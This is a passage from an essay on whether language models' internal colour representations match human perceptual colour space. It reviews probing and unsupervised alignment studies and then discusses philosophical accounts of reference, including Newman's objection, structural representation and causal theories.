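The similarities agreed weakly, but more than chance would explain. BERT's best layer had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.24 with CIELAB, so the two agreed about 62% of the time on which of two similarities was greater, compared with 50% for guessing. fastText word vectors scored 0.23, and a table of word co-occurrences scored 0.17. BERT's average over all layers was 0.19, so these figures give little reason to think that BERT had learned more about colour than the word vectors had.

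In a second test, a linear map predicted the samples' CIELAB coordinates from the models' vectors, with selectivity of up to 0.78. The vector for each sample was an average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people had chosen each name. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who chose the names could see the samples. Even if every name had an arbitrary vector, a linear map could largely recover the weights and predict the colour from them.

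Colour names matched better if they often modified nouns and less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army". Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this is because warm colours more often belong to objects people need to talk about.

The latest comparison covers newer models, but the match is not much closer. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, measured every layer of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the best CKA scores against CIELAB were 0.20 to 0.26, and the final layers scored 0.08 to 0.17. In three of the five text-only models, the best layer was always the first, which holds word vectors the model has not yet processed.

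Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", had best scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for others, such as "dull teal". Much of the match may come from a few common words. The models' arrangements of the same colours in different languages agreed better, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the first layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language rather than colour perception. However, languages share word fragments, which could raise the agreement between them, so the two kinds of score are not quite comparable.

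Colour may be an unusually hard case for models trained only on text. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Vectors that Llama 3 70B derived from verbal descriptions matched their choices 52% of the time, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing.

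### Matching colours without labels

All these scores depend on knowing which vector belongs to which colour, as in Laakso and Cottrell's networks. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tried to do without that knowledge. They had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged how dissimilar two colours looked, for pairs drawn from a set of 93. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, identifying each colour by its hex code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen emits.

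Their method looks for the matching Γ that makes the following sum small:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is people's rating of the difference between colours i and j, D′ₖₗ is the model's rating of the difference between k and l, and Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching i with k. The sum is small when pairs that people rate as very different are matched with pairs that the model also rates as very different. The researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the result with the smallest sum. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to check the matches.

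| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (red, green and blue values) | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would be correct 1.1% of the time. CIELAB's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but its distances were almost useless for finding the right match. Distances can therefore correlate well without capturing the differences needed to tell one colour from another.

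GPT-4's result is impressive but provides little evidence about learning from text alone, because its training also included images. The hex codes gave both models numerical information about each colour, and the ratings are outputs, which need not reflect the distances between the models' internal states. GPT-3.5 is the better test of learning from text alone, and it usually matched a colour with a similar one instead of the right one.

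In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi applied the method to networks that process images. They compared sixteen networks with human judgements, and CLIP seemed to come closest.

### Six hues and twelve relabellings

Suppose a model places red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are then 1 apart, hues two steps apart are about 1.73 apart, and opposites are 2 apart. If we number the hues k = 0 to 5, we can change the labels in either of these ways without changing any distance:

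k → n + k or k → n − k (both modulo 6)

We can move every colour label n places around the circle, or move the labels and also reverse their order. Each method has six choices of n, so together they give 12 of the 720 ways to assign the labels, and these 12 preserve every distance between labels. One is the original assignment and the other 11 are wrong. In one of the wrong assignments, "red" labels cyan and "yellow" labels blue.

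Human colour space is less regular. The table shows the straight-line CIELAB distances between neighbouring colours in this set of six, each displayed at full strength on a standard computer screen.

| Neighbours | Distance |
|---|---|
| red, yellow | 114 |
| yellow, green | 66 |
| green, cyan | 105 |
| cyan, blue | 169 |
| blue, magenta | 58 |
| magenta, red | 129 |

No two distances are equal, so each of the 11 wrong assignments moves at least one pair of neighbours onto a pair that is a different distance apart. The distances differ partly because the yellow is almost as light as white and the blue is dark.

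In practice, the irregularity of colour space can identify the right labels only if it is larger than the errors in the model's distances. If a model agrees with CIELAB on only 62% of comparisons, its distances could easily fit a wrong assignment of labels just as well as the right one.

Even a perfect and unique match between a model's vectors and the colours would not amount to reference. A map of an imaginary island might happen to fit exactly one real island without being a map of that island. Matching also works in both directions, so the colours would match the vectors too, but colours are not about vectors.

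Reference does not seem to require a match either. Kawakita and colleagues also collected ratings from 257 people with red–green colour blindness, and the method matched only 7.5% of their colours with those of people with typical vision. Most people would still accept that a colour-blind person who calls a fire engine red is talking about red.

### Newman's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would be almost empty. He explained that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between two members of one exactly when another relation holds between their partners. For example, a set of dots, some joined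 by lines, can have the same structure as a group of people, some of whom know each other.

Any six objects, such as a kettle, a shoe, a bridge, a coin, a violin and a potato, can be given the structure of the colour circle. We can pair each object with a different one of the six hues and define a relation that holds between two objects exactly when their hues are neighbours on the circle. The claim that *some* relation among the objects has this structure therefore establishes only that there are six of them.

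An obvious reply is that this relation is artificial, and that the claim should cover only real relations. Newman considers four things named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the others but does not link the others to one another. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has exactly this structure, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Excluding trivial relations requires a way to tell which relations are important, and on Russell's view we know nothing about the relations except which things they link. Newman concludes that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation that we already understand. (Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, disagrees, arguing that the charge of triviality does not show such claims to be uninformative.)

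The colour experiments are not trivial in this way, because they compare two specific relations that might have been unrelated: the angles between vectors and how similar colours look. Søgaard (2025) makes this reply in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, noting that a language model's measure of distance is fixed in advance.

This answers only half of the objection, because it specifies the relation inside the model but not the one in the world. The researchers themselves chose to compare the model with perceived similarity among colours. The regular circle of hues would match six alternate months equally well if closeness in the year replaced closeness in hue. If a model's internal relations are supposed to determine what its features are about, something must also determine which relation in the world they should match.

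### Relations that a system uses

One candidate is how the system uses its relations. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that the system *exploit* a correspondence. Roughly, the system must respond to relations among its internal states and succeed because those relations correspond to relations in the world. This would rule out the kettle and the shoe, since nothing depends on their artificial relation.

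In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga describes a test that Shea and others have proposed. If a system uses a correspondence between relations, weakening that correspondence should make the system less successful, even if each internal state remains linked to the right thing. Suppose a cell in a cricket's ear fires 50 times faster when a bat's ultrasound is present. If we made it fire 100 times faster instead, the cricket would escape just as often, so the cricket does not use the ratio between the two rates.

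The best-known positive case is the rat's *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, and before a run they can fire in the order the rat will visit those places. If the rat chooses a route by comparing the lengths of these sequences, it uses relations among cells to learn about relations among places.

None of the colour studies ran this test on a language model. A researcher could move the vectors for "red" and "orange" apart, adjust the later layers to keep each word identifiable, and see whether the model gets worse at tasks involving colour. If performance does not drop, the closeness of the two vectors would be like the cricket's firing ratio.

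Søgaard thinks that language models already meet Shea's standard, because they use differences between vectors to draw analogies and because models whose spaces match other representations more closely tend to perform better. The use of vector differences is good evidence that models respond to relations among their vectors. The link between match and performance is weaker evidence, because a larger model or more training data could improve both. Frances Egan also objects that Shea's criterion for the right kind of explanation depends on what is convenient for us, which seems unsuited to fixing what a state represents.

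Artiga doubts that exploited structure is what makes something a clear case of representation. On a loose definition of exploitation, even the cricket's cell exploits structure, because its two states correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound. Stricter definitions exclude the cell by adding conditions, such as the ability to represent things that are absent, and these conditions may explain most of what makes a case clear. This objection concerns whether a state represents at all, so a relationalist could accept it and still hold that exploited relations help determine what a state represents when it does represent something.

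### Adding anchors

Another reply is to link a few words directly to the world and let relations determine the rest, as with the features for "hot" and "cold". On the regular circle of six hues, fixing "red" leaves two possible assignments, the right one and its mirror image. Fixing a second hue rules out the mirror image, unless that hue is cyan, which is opposite red and so stays in place when the circle is reflected. In a three-dimensional space such as CIELAB, exact distances to four anchors determine every other position if the anchors do not lie in one plane.

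In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a language model can extend its anchors in this way. They used 367 colour names with RGB codes. Each prompt gave the model some of these pairs, such as the primary and secondary colours and shades of red, and asked it to name a colour outside this group, such as navy blue, from its code.

They also tested worlds in which the model could not succeed by remembering the true codes. In some, they rotated the space of codes, so that the names had the wrong codes but the distances between them stayed the same. In another, they shuffled the names. GPT-3 answered correctly at the following rates.

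| | True codes | Rotated codes | Shuffled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did about equally well with the true and the rotated codes, but much worse when shuffling destroyed the relations. The four smaller GPT-2 models scored at most 11% on their first answers with the true codes.

GPT-3 may have succeeded partly by repeating the name of the example with the closest colour code, since the scoring accepted "blue" for "navy blue". Repetition would also work with rotated codes and fail with shuffled ones. But Patel and Pavlick found the same pattern, with lower scores, when they accepted only the full name, which repetition could not produce.

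These results support the idea that relations can extend a few anchors to a whole domain. They also show that the relations GPT-3 had learned did not tie "red" to its true code, since the model could use a rotated code just as readily. The examples in the prompt determined which code it used, and they linked words to numbers, not to colours.

### Meaning without reference

A relationalist can instead accept that words in these models have only inferential meaning, which consists in relations between expressions. In a model, "scarlet" can imply "red", and "red all over" can rule out "green all over", without "red" referring to anything. This inferential meaning resembles narrow meaning in Block's two-factor theory. Words such as "blood" and "lemon" help to distinguish "red" from "yellow", but on this view they do not refer to anything either.

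Søgaard sorts the debate into five existing positions. On the first, language models have no semantics at all, and on the second, which Piantadosi and Hill hold, they have only inferential semantics. The other three also allow reference, but disagree about its source:

- structural similarity between the model and what it represents
- the model's place in a chain of communication
- training on human feedback, so that only chatbots refer

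Søgaard defends a sixth position, on which both internal structure and external links can provide reference, with structure suited to colour words and chains of communication to proper names. But on this account, structure directly supports only *weak* reference, which relates a model to another representation of the world, such as human colour ratings, rather than to the world itself. This limit is sensible, but it leaves open what links those other representations to colours.

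The appeal to chains of communication comes from Saul Kripke's causal theory of names. Someone is called James because people gave him the name and others picked it up from them, not because he fits a description. Similarly, a model might refer to red because its training text came from people who used the word "red" for red things. Its vectors would not need to resemble colours. Søgaard objects that this is too permissive, since a model that had learned only that full stops often precede capital letters would belong to the same chain. A defender could require the model to have learned enough to use the word competently, but would then need some of the internal structure that the theory was meant to avoid.

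The general difficulty is explaining how vectors inside a language model could be about things outside the text, regardless of how people interpret them. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) call this the *vector grounding problem*. They answer that a state has to carry information about something in the world, and has to have been selected, for instance by training, because it carries that information.

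Søgaard takes them to hold that only training on human feedback provides reference, and objects with an example of two identical models, only one of which has been trained on feedback, which happened to change nothing. Søgaard thinks it would be absurd if only that model could refer. But a theory that makes reference depend on history can accept this result, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money even though no examination would reveal the difference.

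### What an atomist gains and owes

An atomist such as Fodor has a simple answer to the relabelling problem. The concept RED is about red because red things cause it and cyan things do not. Causation is a specific relation, so the atomist is claiming more than that *some* relation links concepts and colours. Newman's argument may still be a problem for causal accounts beyond this simple case, though. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that the objection extends to every causal theory of perception.

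The atomist has a more immediate difficulty with a model trained only on text, since no red thing ever acts on the model directly. The model's feature for red responds to words. Fodor's theory allows a concept to have other causes, but only if their links to the concept depend on the right cause's link to it. If everyone began calling red things "green" tomorrow, a trained model would still respond to the printed word "red" as before, so its response no longer depends on red things. By Fodor's test, the feature seems to be about the word, or about text about red.

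The atomist could instead argue from training that the feature is about red things, since it would never have formed if red things had not led people to write "red". But the chain from a ripe tomato to the training text also includes reflected light, the writer's experience of red and the decision to mention it. The atomist needs a reason to say the feature is about red things and not about one of these later links.

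Models that accept images avoid part of this problem, because photographs provide a causal link to red things that does not depend on anyone's words, as they did for the bridge feature. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference in how well colour terms matched CIELAB between text-only models and two models also trained on images or video. For an atomist, the models trained on images or video could still have a better claim to represent red, because of their link to red things. If similarity relations alone determine meaning, these results give no reason to treat the two kinds of model differently.
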